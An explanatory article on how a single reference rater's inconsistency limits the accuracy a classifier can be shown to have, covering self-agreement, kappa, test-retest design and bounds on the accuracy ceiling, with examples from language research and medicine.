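# How one rater's inconsistency limits the accuracy an automated rating system can be shown to have

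## Testing a classifier against one person's labels

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. To test one, researchers usually have a person sort some of the same items and count how often the program and the person agree. The person's answers serve as the answer key, so any inconsistency in them affects every score researchers compute.

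Suppose a training course for counsellors has 400 recorded conversations, each between a trainee and a client. An expert listens to every recording and marks it "pass" if the trainee heard the client's problem out before giving advice, and "fail" if not. A classifier marks the same recordings from their transcripts, and the trainees mark their own conversations. The organisers then compare both sets of marks with the expert's. The classifier matches the expert on 312 recordings (78%), and the trainees match on 280 (70%).

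These numbers are invented, but both kinds of comparison are common. *Scaling up the evaluation of psychotherapy* (Atkins, Steyvers and colleagues, 2014) tested a text classifier against human judgments of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons to change. *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* (Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2022) compared practitioners' ratings of their own sessions with those of independent observers. Whether the classifier got 22% of the recordings wrong, and the speakers 30%, depends on whether the expert's marks can be treated as the correct answers.

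### Reference labels and the people who give them

A *reference label* is the label researchers treat as correct when they test other ratings, and the *reference rater* is the person who gave it. Here the expert is the reference rater and the 400 marks are the reference labels.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes "ground truth" from "gold labels", terms that researchers often use interchangeably. Ground truth is the true value of whatever the rater was trying to judge, which may be unknown or disputed. Gold labels are a stand-in for it, often from experts. A widely used mushroom dataset, discussed in *Position* (2026), illustrates the difference. Its labels, edible or poisonous, come from an Audubon Society field guide, and nobody recorded which mushrooms had unknown edibility. The guide determines a mushroom's reference label but not whether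 the mushroom is poisonous.

Researchers who rely on one person's labels do so mostly because experts are scarce and expensive. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for replacing human raters with language models, expert labels cost so much that researchers most often have just one expert to compare with. That expert labels a small subset of the items, and those labels become the gold labels. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten members of labelling teams, and seven reported that constraints such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. Some labelling is also very slow. For one dataset of brain scans, neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images by hand.

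Many studies compromise by having a second rater label only some of the items. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 chatbot responses to check a language model used as the classifier, and a second expert labelled 100 of those. The reference rater is not always an expert. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), an author who was not a clinician labelled 200 answers to questions about medical images. Some studies use larger panels. In *Substance over Style* (2025), three experts rated each of the 155 coaching conversations, though the paper acknowledges that expert evaluation is not always practical.

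A single rater can also be a deliberate choice. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to analysing records of what AI systems did, advises that one careful person may be enough for an objective feature, such as whether a software command succeeded, while subjective features need several raters. That seems sensible, but the guide also allows for extra graders on objective features to catch lapses of attention, which even careful people have when the answer is not in doubt.

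### Three things that "accuracy" can mean

Accuracy is the share of items on which a prediction matches the right answer. With a single reference rater, the calculation uses the label the rater recorded as the right answer and doesn't check it against what happened in the conversation. The 78% in the example is therefore *measured accuracy*, the share of items on which the classifier's label matches the rater's recorded label.

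Two other quantities go by the same name, and their definitions depend on what the expert would have said on other occasions. Suppose the expert could judge one recording many times, with no memory of earlier answers. Nobody can run this experiment, but psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, have long reasoned from imaginary versions of it. The expert might answer "pass" nine times in ten. "Pass" is then the expert's *usual label* for that recording. The *flip rate*, *e*, is the probability that a single label differs from the usual one, which is 0.1 here.

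A rater can make two kinds of error. *Random error* is variation between a rater's passes over the same item. *Consistent error* is a mistake the rater repeats on every pass, so the usual label itself is wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate both with people who check factual claims. In the example of random error, a rater marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on the first pass and false on the second, perhaps because of tiredness or distraction. In the example of consistent error, a rater without medical knowledge twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures, and asking that rater again would not help.

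*Accuracy against the usual label* is the share of items on which a prediction matches the rater's usual label. *Accuracy against the truth* is the share on which it matches the fact that the rater was trying to judge, where there is such a fact. Five recordings are enough to pull the three quantities apart:

| Recording | Correct mark | Expert's usual label | Label the expert recorded | Classifier |
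|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 3 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 4 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The classifier's measured accuracy is two out of five, since it matches the recorded label only on recordings 1 and 4. Its accuracy is four out of five against the expert's usual label and three out of five against the truth. On recordings 2 and 3 the expert slipped, so the classifier's correct answers are scored as errors. On recording 4 the classifier reproduces a standing misconception of the expert's, and its wrong answer is scored as correct. Recording 5 is the only one on which the classifier is wrong by all three standards.

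In a real validation the organisers have only the last two columns, so measured accuracy is the only one of the three that they can compute directly. They may need one of the others. If they plan to let the classifier take over the expert's marking, they need to know how often it matches the expert's usual label, because they don't want it to reproduce the expert's lapses. To find out which trainees interrupt their clients, they need to know how often it matches the truth.

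Sometimes there is no truth separate from the person's own judgment. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, uses participants' ratings of their own conversations as its reference. Probably no outside fact could show that a participant was wrong about how clear their own feelings were. It still makes sense to talk about the participant's usual label, because they might answer the same question differently on another day.

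### Agreement, with and without chance

Nobody can observe a rater's usual label directly, but a rater can label the same items twice. *Self-agreement*, also called intra-rater agreement, is the share of items that a rater labels the same way both times. If the expert marked all 400 recordings again a month later and gave 328 of them the same mark as before, self-agreement would be 82%. *Inter-rater agreement* is the share of items to which two different raters give the same label. If a second expert marked the recordings and matched the first on 300, inter-rater agreement would be 75%.

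Low inter-rater agreement doesn't prove that either rater is inconsistent. Chew and colleagues imagine two people who each judge twice whether the remark "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes both times and the other says no both times. Each agrees perfectly with themselves but never with the other, and if offensiveness is a matter of personal judgment, neither has made an error.

Raw percentages of agreement are flawed because they include agreement that occurs by chance. Two people who flip coins to decide whether a picture shows a guitar will agree about half the time without looking at it. If each rolls a die instead and answers "guitar" only on a six, they will agree 72% of the time, in an example from Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*. Chance agreement increases as the answers become more lopsided.

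The usual correction is *kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, states it as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the raters' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 1 when they agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

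For a worked case, Gwet (2008), in *Intrarater Reliability*, adapts some published data on a medical student who examined 100 people for lung abnormalities on two occasions:

| First examination | Second: present | Second: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 74 | 1 | 75 |
| Absent | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The student gave the same answer both times for 74 + 15 = 89 people, so observed agreement is 0.89. Chance agreement is what we would expect if the student had kept the same overall proportions but given the answers without regard to the patient. Both answers would then be "present" with probability 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.63 and both "absent" with probability 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, for a total of 0.67. Kappa is (0.89 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.22 / 0.33, or about 0.67. (Gwet prints 0.673 because the sum uses 0.21 instead of 0.25.) The student's 89% agreement is therefore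 only two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Both sets of answers here come from one person, so this kappa measures self-agreement. The same calculation measures inter-rater agreement when the columns hold a second rater's answers, or how well a classifier matches the reference rater when they hold the classifier's answers.

### Reliability and validity

All these agreement figures measure *reliability*, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated, rather than *validity*, which is whether it is correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. Measuring the wrong quantity is a worse problem. If someone steps on a bathroom scale to find their height, averaging repeated readings will only give them a more precise measurement of their weight.

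For ratings on a scale, reliability is defined as the share of the variance in the ratings that repeats when the same items are rated again. Gwet illustrates this with two cholesterol readings from each of ten people. One person's readings are 152 and 155, and another's are 202 and 210. Readings from the same person differ by a few points, while readings from different people can differ by dozens. By this calculation, differences between people account for 97.3% of the variation. That figure would not change if the laboratory's equipment added twenty points to every reading.

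The vocabulary of this field makes the distinction easy to miss. The basic equation of psychological measurement, observed score = true score + error, goes back to a paper that the economist Francis Edgeworth read in 1888. His main example was the marking of student essays. *True scores* (Borsboom, 2005) recounts that he proposed to treat the average judgment of competent critics as the true one. "True" here means what the judges would say on average, so if all the critics overrate ornate prose, an ornate essay has a high true score.

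The expert in the example could likewise mistake a warm tone of voice for patient listening, mark all 400 recordings identically on two passes, and reach a self-agreement of 100% while being wrong about many of them. Adding raters doesn't remove this problem. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) looked at 1,600 text summaries scored by a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers. The two panels' combined scores differed enough that an automated judge followed the experts' fairly well and the crowdworkers' hardly at all. Both sets of combined scores were reliable, so reliability could not show which panel to believe.

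So self-agreement is evidence only of reliability, but it bears directly on the 78% and the 70%. Raters do contradict themselves, and if the expert would change some of the 400 labels on a second pass, the answer key contains random errors that no other listener could have predicted, however good their judgment. Even a classifier that gave the expert's usual label on every recording would lose points on those errors, and so would a perfectly candid speaker. Scores against this key therefore have a *ceiling*, the highest expected score that any predictor can reach against the reference labels without access to the rater's random errors.

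## How often a rater contradicts their own earlier label

The organisers of the counselling course can estimate how much random error their answer key contains by running a test-retest study, in which the expert marks some of the recordings a second time. This needs only more of the same expert's time, but very few language technology researchers do it.

### Running a test-retest study

The organisers must first choose which recordings the expert will label again. A random sample is best, because the expert's self-agreement on it estimates their self-agreement on all 400. A sample of difficult recordings would make the expert look less consistent than they are, and a sample of easy ones would make them look more consistent.

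The sample also has to be large enough. If the expert re-marks 100 recordings and 82 of the marks match, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or about 0.038, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 90%. With a similar match rate on only 30 recordings, the interval would run from 68% to 96%. James recommends reporting confidence intervals with measures of agreement.

The expert must not see their first labels, or they will review their old decisions instead of making new ones. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024), an annotator sorted news articles by topic a second time with the same instructions but no access to the earlier labels. Medical researchers sometimes hide other information as well. In *Early identification of neoadjuvant therapy non-response via multimodal immune-imaging biomarkers*,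 a pathologist re-read biopsy slides after eight weeks without seeing the first readings or the patients' clinical data, which might have suggested an answer.

Shuffling the order makes it harder to recognise a recording by the ones around it, and mixing repeats with new recordings hides which ones are repeats. Campagner and Cabitza (2020), in *Introducing New Measures of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement*, did both when they asked 13 radiologists to look for abnormalities in knee scans. They scattered six copies each of two scans through a sequence of more than 200. The radiologists also rated each case's complexity and their own confidence, and those ratings varied enough between identical copies that the researchers suspected nobody had noticed the repeats.

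Some tasks allow other ways to disguise a repeated item. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses from language models, and the researchers swapped the order of the two responses when they showed a pair again. Each repeat rating fell within one point of the first on a five-point scale. That is a lenient standard, since two ratings picked at random from the scale would meet it 52% of the time.

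Finally, the organisers compare the two sets of marks by the percentage that match and by kappa. For ordered scales, a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. Many studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as kappa but can handle missing labels and more than two raters. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that calculates alpha from any items a rater has labelled twice.

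### Memory and changing standards

The hardest choice is how long to wait before asking the rater to label the same items again. A rater who remembers an earlier answer tends to repeat it, even if it was a mistake. Suppose the expert would match their own labels 82% of the time with no memory of them, but remembers half of the labels and copies those. Observed self-agreement is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 91%. The answer key contains as many random errors as before, but the observed mismatch rate falls from 18% to 9%. In general, if a rater copies a share *m* of the labels from memory and would otherwise match at rate *s*, observed self-agreement is *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*.

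A long wait creates a different problem, because the rater's standards can change. After another year of teaching, the expert might decide that a trainee who asks one good question before giving advice deserves a pass. The expert would then usually label some recordings differently than before, and the study counts that change together with random error. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied this kind of change. It compared the labels that annotators gave to the same texts before and after a larger labelling job, to find out how their competence had developed.

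Two studies have measured how self-agreement falls with time. In *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010), annotators linked the words of Chinese sentences to the words of their English translations, then repeated the task later. Agreement between an annotator's first and second sets of links was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month. These figures are F-scores, which combine the share of first-set links that recur in the second set with the share of second-set links that were already in the first. Disagreement therefore about tripled between one week and one month, from 1.8% to 5.5%.

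Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found much more inconsistency, and over shorter periods. Crowdworkers rated how positive or negative English words and phrases were, from −4 to 4. They rated 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and differed more often when the gap was longer.

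Fading memory would explain both results, but so would a gradual drift in standards. The direction of the changed labels provides a partial check for drift. If a rater's usual labels stay the same and only random error differs between the passes, changes from "pass" to "fail" should be about as common as changes from "fail" to "pass". The medical student in Gwet's table changed 11 answers, ten of them from "absent" to "present". If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 1.2% of the time, so the student had probably become more willing to report an abnormality. The check can miss a drift that makes a rater stricter about some items and more lenient about others.

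### A review and an experiment in language research

For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched the main online archive of computational linguistics in September 2022 and found 56 papers that reported self-agreement, out of more than 80,000. That proportion, under 0.07%, exaggerates the neglect because, as the researchers acknowledge, many of the other papers had no use for the measure. But 56 is still very few for a field that depends so heavily on human labels, and more than half of those papers were about machine translation.

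Fifteen of the 56 papers gave too little information to work out how long raters waited before labeling an item again. In most of the others, raters repeated items in the same session, when memory is likely to inflate their measured consistency most. In the rest, the interval ranged from a few minutes to a year.

The researchers then ran their own experiment with crowdworkers and four existing datasets. The workers judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neither, whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and whether an expression referred to anything (the "it" in "it is raining" does not). Each task had 50 items. Two weeks later the researchers invited the workers back to label the same items. Thirty people started and 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

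| Task | Possible labels | Self-agreement | Inter-rater agreement | Kappa, self | Kappa, inter-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Reference | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% | 0.23 | 0.04 |

On average, people contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. Individual consistency ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless workers can't account for this. An earlier study of hate speech (Abercrombie et al., 2023) found almost the same average consistency, 74.5%.

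The 74% can't be applied to labelling in general, because the researchers deliberately picked items on which the datasets' original annotators had disagreed, and people probably contradict themselves less on ordinary items. Dropout may have pushed the figure the other way, if the 14 people who left were less careful than the 16 who stayed. With 50 items per task, the differences between tasks are also uncertain. The experiment does show that one label from one person is an unreliable standard of correctness on contested items, even for tasks that researchers usually regard as objective.

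Abercrombie and colleagues had also hoped that self-agreement could help explain why people disagree about an item. They proposed that if raters differ from one another but each sticks to their own answer, the item is probably subjective. If they contradict themselves as well, it is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling was careless.

To test the idea, two researchers with backgrounds in computational linguistics read the items and labeled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47 for entailment but only 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for reference. They resolved their differences in discussion with a third researcher, but the resulting categories had no significant relationship with the crowdworkers' agreement (p = 0.26).

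The proposal could still be right, because categories that two trained people can barely agree on are a poor test of it. But high self-agreement on a disputed item is not yet proof that the item is a matter of opinion.

### Experts who repeated their own work

An expert might contradict themselves less often than the crowdworkers, who had no special training. In three studies where one person repeated their own labelling, the results differed considerably depending on what the person had to decide.

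The news annotator in Kuzman and Ljubešić's study labelled 1,129 articles to provide the reference labels for a test of GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The annotator chose among 17 topics, such as sport, politics and religion, and labelled 339 of the articles a second time. Alpha between the two passes was 0.80. GPT-4o repeated its own labels more consistently, with an alpha of 0.93, though a model can also repeat its mistakes. A second person labelled the same 339 articles and reached an alpha of 0.73 with the first annotator. Since the first annotator's agreement with themselves was only slightly higher, much of the disagreement between the two people may have come from inconsistency rather than a difference of opinion.

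*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) studied narration that tells blind and partially sighted viewers what is happening on screen. One professional describer for German and one for Italian gave each sample a star rating and tagged its errors from a list of 24 types. The describers did not know that some samples were by human professionals. For each language, the researchers repeated 30 clips containing 90 descriptions.

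The experts were fairly consistent about how good a sample was, with a kappa of 0.80 for the German star ratings and 0.72 for the Italian ones. They were less consistent about what was wrong with it. The Italian expert's kappa was 0.66 for phrasing that sounded like translated English and 0.56 for bad grammar, but 0.29 for a poor description of a character and 0.19 for a missing name.

The lowest figure was the German expert's kappa of 0.04 for "contextual gap", a tag for missing information that makes the narration confusing. Judging from the published figures, the expert used this tag about eight times on each pass but gave it to only one description both times. The two passes still agree on about 84% of descriptions, because most didn't get the tag on either pass. A reader who saw only that percentage would conclude that the expert could identify contextual gaps reliably.

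Rios and colleagues suggest that the experts labeled objective categories more consistently than subjective ones. That fits the language errors but not some of the other categories. Kappa was only 0.26 in Italian and 0.45 in German for whether the narration describes the wrong action, which sounds like a factual question. Both experts also had a low kappa for "wrong character" (0.28 and 0.32). With so few repeated clips, each of these values could easily have been quite different.

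The least consistent labels are in Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*. One expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption", "negotiation" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were moderately stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth, but kappa for the functions was only 0.17 to 0.29. The reader had devised the seven functions, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement.

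In two of the myths, the reader tended to assign much the same sequence of functions in each run but to start them one step earlier or later. This looks more like uncertainty about where one stage of a story ends and the next begins than like guessing.

Shvets argues that the time between runs can't explain why labels were less stable than boundaries, because both came from the same runs. This doesn't quite follow, since a reader's interpretation could change faster over several months than their sense of where an episode ends. Shvets also regards the changes as legitimate reinterpretation, not error. Either way, a classifier tested against one of these readings would lose points unless it could predict which interpretation the reader would favour that month.

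### Figures from medicine

Doctors' agreement with their own earlier diagnoses has attracted more attention, perhaps because a changed diagnosis can mean a changed treatment. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight US states read the same 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a paper about a new way to image tissue, cites rates for pathologists who re-read breast biopsies after what it says was six months. They repeated their diagnosis in 92% of cases of invasive cancer, 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and 53% of cases of benign tissue with atypia (cells that look unusual but are not cancerous).

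These pathologists were experienced and doing their normal work, but their consistency ranged from very good to little better than a coin flip, depending on the diagnosis. A single average would have hidden this variation. A classifier tested on one pathologist's labels could look excellent on invasive cancer and very poor on atypia even if it judged both equally well.

Higher figures come from *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, which describes a worldwide course for 751 pathologists. PD-L1 is a protein that helps doctors decide which patients should receive immunotherapy, and the pathologists judged whether its level in a tumour sample reached certain cutoffs. They scored 15 samples one day and the same samples again the next. Across 4,441 pairs of scores, self-agreement was 95.9% at the 1% cutoff (kappa 0.87) and 91.4% at the 50% cutoff (kappa 0.83). Learning the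 same scoring rules should have made the pathologists more consistent, but with only 15 samples and a one-day gap, they could also easily have remembered their first scores.

Campagner and Cabitza found the opposite when they hid six copies of each of two knee scans among other cases read by 13 radiologists. For each scan, they calculated the probability that two answers drawn from the same radiologist's set would match. For a yes-or-no question, this probability can't fall below 0.50, the value for someone who says "abnormal" three times and "normal" three times. The average was 0.58 for one scan and 0.51 for the other. The highest value for any radiologist was 0.72, which corresponds to five answers one way and one the other, so no radiologist gave the same answer to all six copies of either scan.

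The same radiologists averaged 0.82 when the researchers scored them against the dataset's original labels. This is compatible with their low self-agreement because a senior colleague had rated both of the repeated scans as medium to hard, and two scans can't represent a whole dataset. Campagner and Cabitza warn against reading low self-agreement as a lack of skill. They also checked whether a radiologist's stated confidence could replace a retest, but the correlation between confidence and self-agreement was 0.22 and not statistically significant.

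### What raises and lowers self-agreement

The number of categories affects the raw percentage. A nine-point scale gives a rater many chances to be off by one, and a scale with only "positive" and "negative" would have hidden many of the changes that Kiritchenko and Mohammad recorded. In the crowdworker experiment, the two tasks with two possible labels had higher self-agreement than the two tasks with three. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that the two-label tasks had easier items. Chance explains at least part of the difference, because the three-label entailment task scores highest on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, just ahead of offensive language.

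The share of borderline items affects self-agreement at least as much. Suppose the expert repeats 95% of their marks on clear recordings and 55% on borderline ones. If 10% of the recordings are borderline, self-agreement is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 91%. If 40% are borderline, it drops to 79%, although the expert is no less careful. So a self-agreement figure from one set of items can't be assumed to hold for another, even when the rater and the instructions are the same.

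Clearer evidence can make a borderline item easy to rate. *Inter-observer and intra-observer variability in immunohistochemical detection of endometrial stromal plasmacytes* compared two ways of finding a type of immune cell in the lining of the womb. Observers' agreement with their own earlier scores, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 to 0.66 with conventional slides and 0.93 to 0.97 with a stain that picks out the cells. Experienced observers were more consistent, but inexperienced ones also did well with the stain.

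Fatigue and inattention probably lower self-agreement too, though none of these studies separates their effect from that of difficult items. Abercrombie and colleagues say that inattention may explain some of their crowdworkers' changed labels. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, which can reveal when a rater is not paying attention. To look for fatigue, the organisers of the counselling course could compare the expert's self-agreement on recordings first marked early in a session with that on recordings first marked at the end of one.

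A rater's standard can drift during a single pass as well as between two passes. An expert who marks 400 recordings over several weeks may become stricter, and so judge the last hundred by a higher standard than the first hundred. If the expert marks some of the earliest recordings again at the end and most of the changes are from "pass" to "fail", the expert probably did become stricter.

Vague instructions leave the rater to decide the same question again each time it comes up. Shvets's readers received the names of the seven functions but no definitions. The expert on the counselling course has to decide whether a trainee heard the client's problem out before giving advice, but may have no rule for whether a brief suggestion halfway through counts as advice. The expert might excuse it in one recording and fail the trainee for it in the next. A written rule would make the marks more consistent,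 even if it was a bad rule.

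## The highest accuracy a classifier can show against an inconsistent rater

If the expert would pass a recording nine times in ten, a classifier that predicts "pass" has a 90% chance of matching the label the expert gave, and one that predicts "fail" has a 10% chance. A classifier without access to the expert's random errors therefore does best by always giving the usual label. The ceiling is its expected score, which is the share of recordings on which the expert gave the usual label. The organisers can't observe this share, but they can calculate limits on it from the expert's self-agreement.

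### One flip rate for every recording

The calculation is simplest if the expert is equally likely to slip on every recording. Suppose the flip rate is 0.15 throughout, and the expert marks all 400 recordings twice, with the same standards and no memory of the first pass. On average, the two passes would compare like this:

| First pass | Second: usual label | Second: other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
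| Usual label | 289 | 51 | 340 |
| Other label | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The rater's two passes match on 289 + 9 = 298 of the 400 recordings, so self-agreement is 74.5%. A classifier that always gave the rater's usual label would match the first pass on 340 recordings, so the highest accuracy a classifier can show is 85%.

In general, two labels match if neither is a slip or if both are. Self-agreement, *a*, is therefore

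a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

The organisers would measure *a* and want to know *e*. Solving the equation for *e* gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

and the ceiling is

1 − e = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

(The equation also has a solution above one half, which is ruled out because the usual label is by definition the one the rater gives most often.) With the self-agreement of 82% from the earlier example, the square root is 0.8, the flip rate is 0.10 and the ceiling is 90%. For very consistent raters, the flip rate is close to half the mismatch rate, so someone who contradicts 5% of their own labels has a flip rate of about 2.6%.

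The classifier in the example matched the expert on 78% of the recordings. That is 22 points below perfect agreement, but if the ceiling is 85%, it is only 7 points below the best score we could expect.

### Why self-agreement is not the ceiling

A classifier can agree with a rater more often than the rater agrees with themselves, so the limit has to come from the formula rather than from the 74.5% retest agreement. A retest compares two noisy labels, while a validation compares one noisy label with a prediction that may be perfectly consistent.

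The expert's second pass disagrees with the first on 102 recordings, 51 where only the first mark was a slip and 51 where only the second was. The steady classifier never slips, so it disagrees with the first pass only on the 60 recordings where the first mark was a slip, including the nine where the expert slipped both times. If the classifier also departed from the usual label at random on 15% of recordings, its expected score would fall to 74.5%, the same as the expert's.

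So a classifier that scored 80% against this expert would predict the recorded marks better than the expert's own second pass does. It could do this by reproducing most of the expert's opinions more consistently than the expert does, without being a better judge of counselling.

### When some recordings are harder than others

No real rater slips equally often on every item. At the other extreme, the expert might always give the same mark to 196 recordings and in effect flip a coin for the other 204. A retest would match on all of the 196 and, on average, half of the 204, which again makes 298. But no classifier can expect to match more than 298 of these marks, because nothing predicts a coin flip. The ceiling is therefore 74.5%, the same as self-agreement.

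Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, modelled labelling with this kind of split, in which raters always agree on easy items and choose labels at random on hard ones. They had seen something similar in their own work on metaphor, where people who returned to their labels after four to eight weeks retracted some of them. They acknowledge that the model is a simplification and that difficulty may come in degrees.

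Equal noise and coin flips are the two extremes. Let *eᵢ* be the flip rate on recording *i*, where *eᵢ* is between 0 and ½. The ceiling is one minus the average of *eᵢ*, and the expected mismatch rate, 1 − *a*, is the average of 2*eᵢ*(1 − *eᵢ*).

The lower limit holds because 1 − *eᵢ* is at least ½, which makes 2*eᵢ*(1 − *eᵢ*) at least *eᵢ*. Two passes are therefore at least as likely to disagree on any recording as a single pass is to be a slip. Averaged over recordings, the mismatch rate is at least the average flip rate, so the ceiling is at least *a*. The ceiling equals *a* only if every flip rate is 0 or ½.

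For the upper limit, write *ē* for the average flip rate. Then

a = 1 − 2ē(1 − ē) + 2 × (variance of the flip rates)

Differences between recordings raise self-agreement without changing the average flip rate. For a given self-agreement, the ceiling is therefore highest when there are no such differences, which is the case the first formula describes. Together the limits are

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

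Real raters will fall in between. If the expert's flip rate were 0.05 on half of the recordings and 0.25 on the other half, the ceiling would still be 85%. Self-agreement would be 76.5%, which gives limits of 76.5% and 86.4%. With two categories, the limits are never more than 12.5 percentage points apart, and the gap shrinks as the rater becomes more consistent. At 90% self-agreement, it is less than five points.

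### Cover and Hart's bounds, and more than two categories

The same inequalities follow from a 1967 result by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart about the nearest-neighbour rule, a simple classifier that gives a new item the label of the most similar item in a labelled collection. As the collection grows, the nearest neighbour becomes practically identical to the new item, so its label is like a second, independent label for the same item. The rule then makes errors as often as two passes by one rater disagree.

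Cover and Hart proved that this error rate is at least *R* and at most 2*R*(1 − *R*), where *R*, called the Bayes error, is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. For two categories, *R* is the average of min(η, 1 − η), where η is the probability that an item receives the first label. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) uses this form. Since min(η, 1 − η) is the flip rate, *R* is the average flip rate and the ceiling is 1 − *R*. Cover and Hart's proof required conditions on how the items are distributed. Devroye (1981) gives a short proof without those conditions in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, using the same algebra for the upper bound as above.

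With several categories, two slips on the same item need not match. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech write the chance of a mismatch on one item as the sum of ηₖ(1 − ηₖ) over the categories, where ηₖ is the probability of label *k*. For *K* categories, Cover and Hart's bounds are

R ≤ mismatch rate ≤ R × (2 − KR / (K − 1))

Rearranged to give the ceiling in terms of self-agreement, they become

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √((K − 1)(Ka − 1))) / K

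When *K* = 2, this is the earlier formula. The ceiling equals the upper limit if the rater has the same flip rate on every item and is equally likely to switch to each of the other categories. It equals the lower limit if, on each item, the rater either always gives the same label or chooses with equal probability among two or more labels.

The number of categories makes little difference to the upper limit on accuracy. If a rater agrees with their own earlier ratings 74.5% of the time, the limit is 85.0% for two categories and 85.7% for three, and it can't exceed √0.745, or 86.3%, for any number of categories.

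These formulas give the following ceilings for the crowdworkers whom Abercrombie and colleagues asked to label the same items twice:

| Task | Possible labels | Self-agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 0.744 | 0.744 to 0.849 |
| Reference | 2 | 0.805 | 0.805 to 0.891 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 0.692 | 0.692 to 0.822 |
| Entailment | 3 | 0.726 | 0.726 to 0.845 |

Each range applies to the average score of a classifier that tries to predict each worker's usual labels. On the offensive-language task, even a flawless classifier of this kind would score, on average, at least 15 points below a perfect score. All of these items were contested, so the ceilings are probably higher for ordinary items.

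### Agreement between people as a supposed limit

Researchers have more often applied the mistaken rule to two different people, claiming that a classifier can't agree with a rater more often than a second rater does. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this claim. They found six papers that stated it outright, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source. A professional literature search service couldn't find a source either.

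Boguslav and Cohen found counterexamples in six papers, which described 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between the human raters. Median agreement in this group was 0.75, and the systems' median score was 0.836. They searched specifically for such cases, so their results can't be used to estimate how common these cases are. The papers also usually measured agreement by kappa and the systems' performance by a different metric. Boguslav and Cohen justify comparing the two by arguing that they coincide when chance agreement is close to zero. Chance agreement is that low in some language tasks, such as picking out names in a text, but not in sorting items into two balanced categories.

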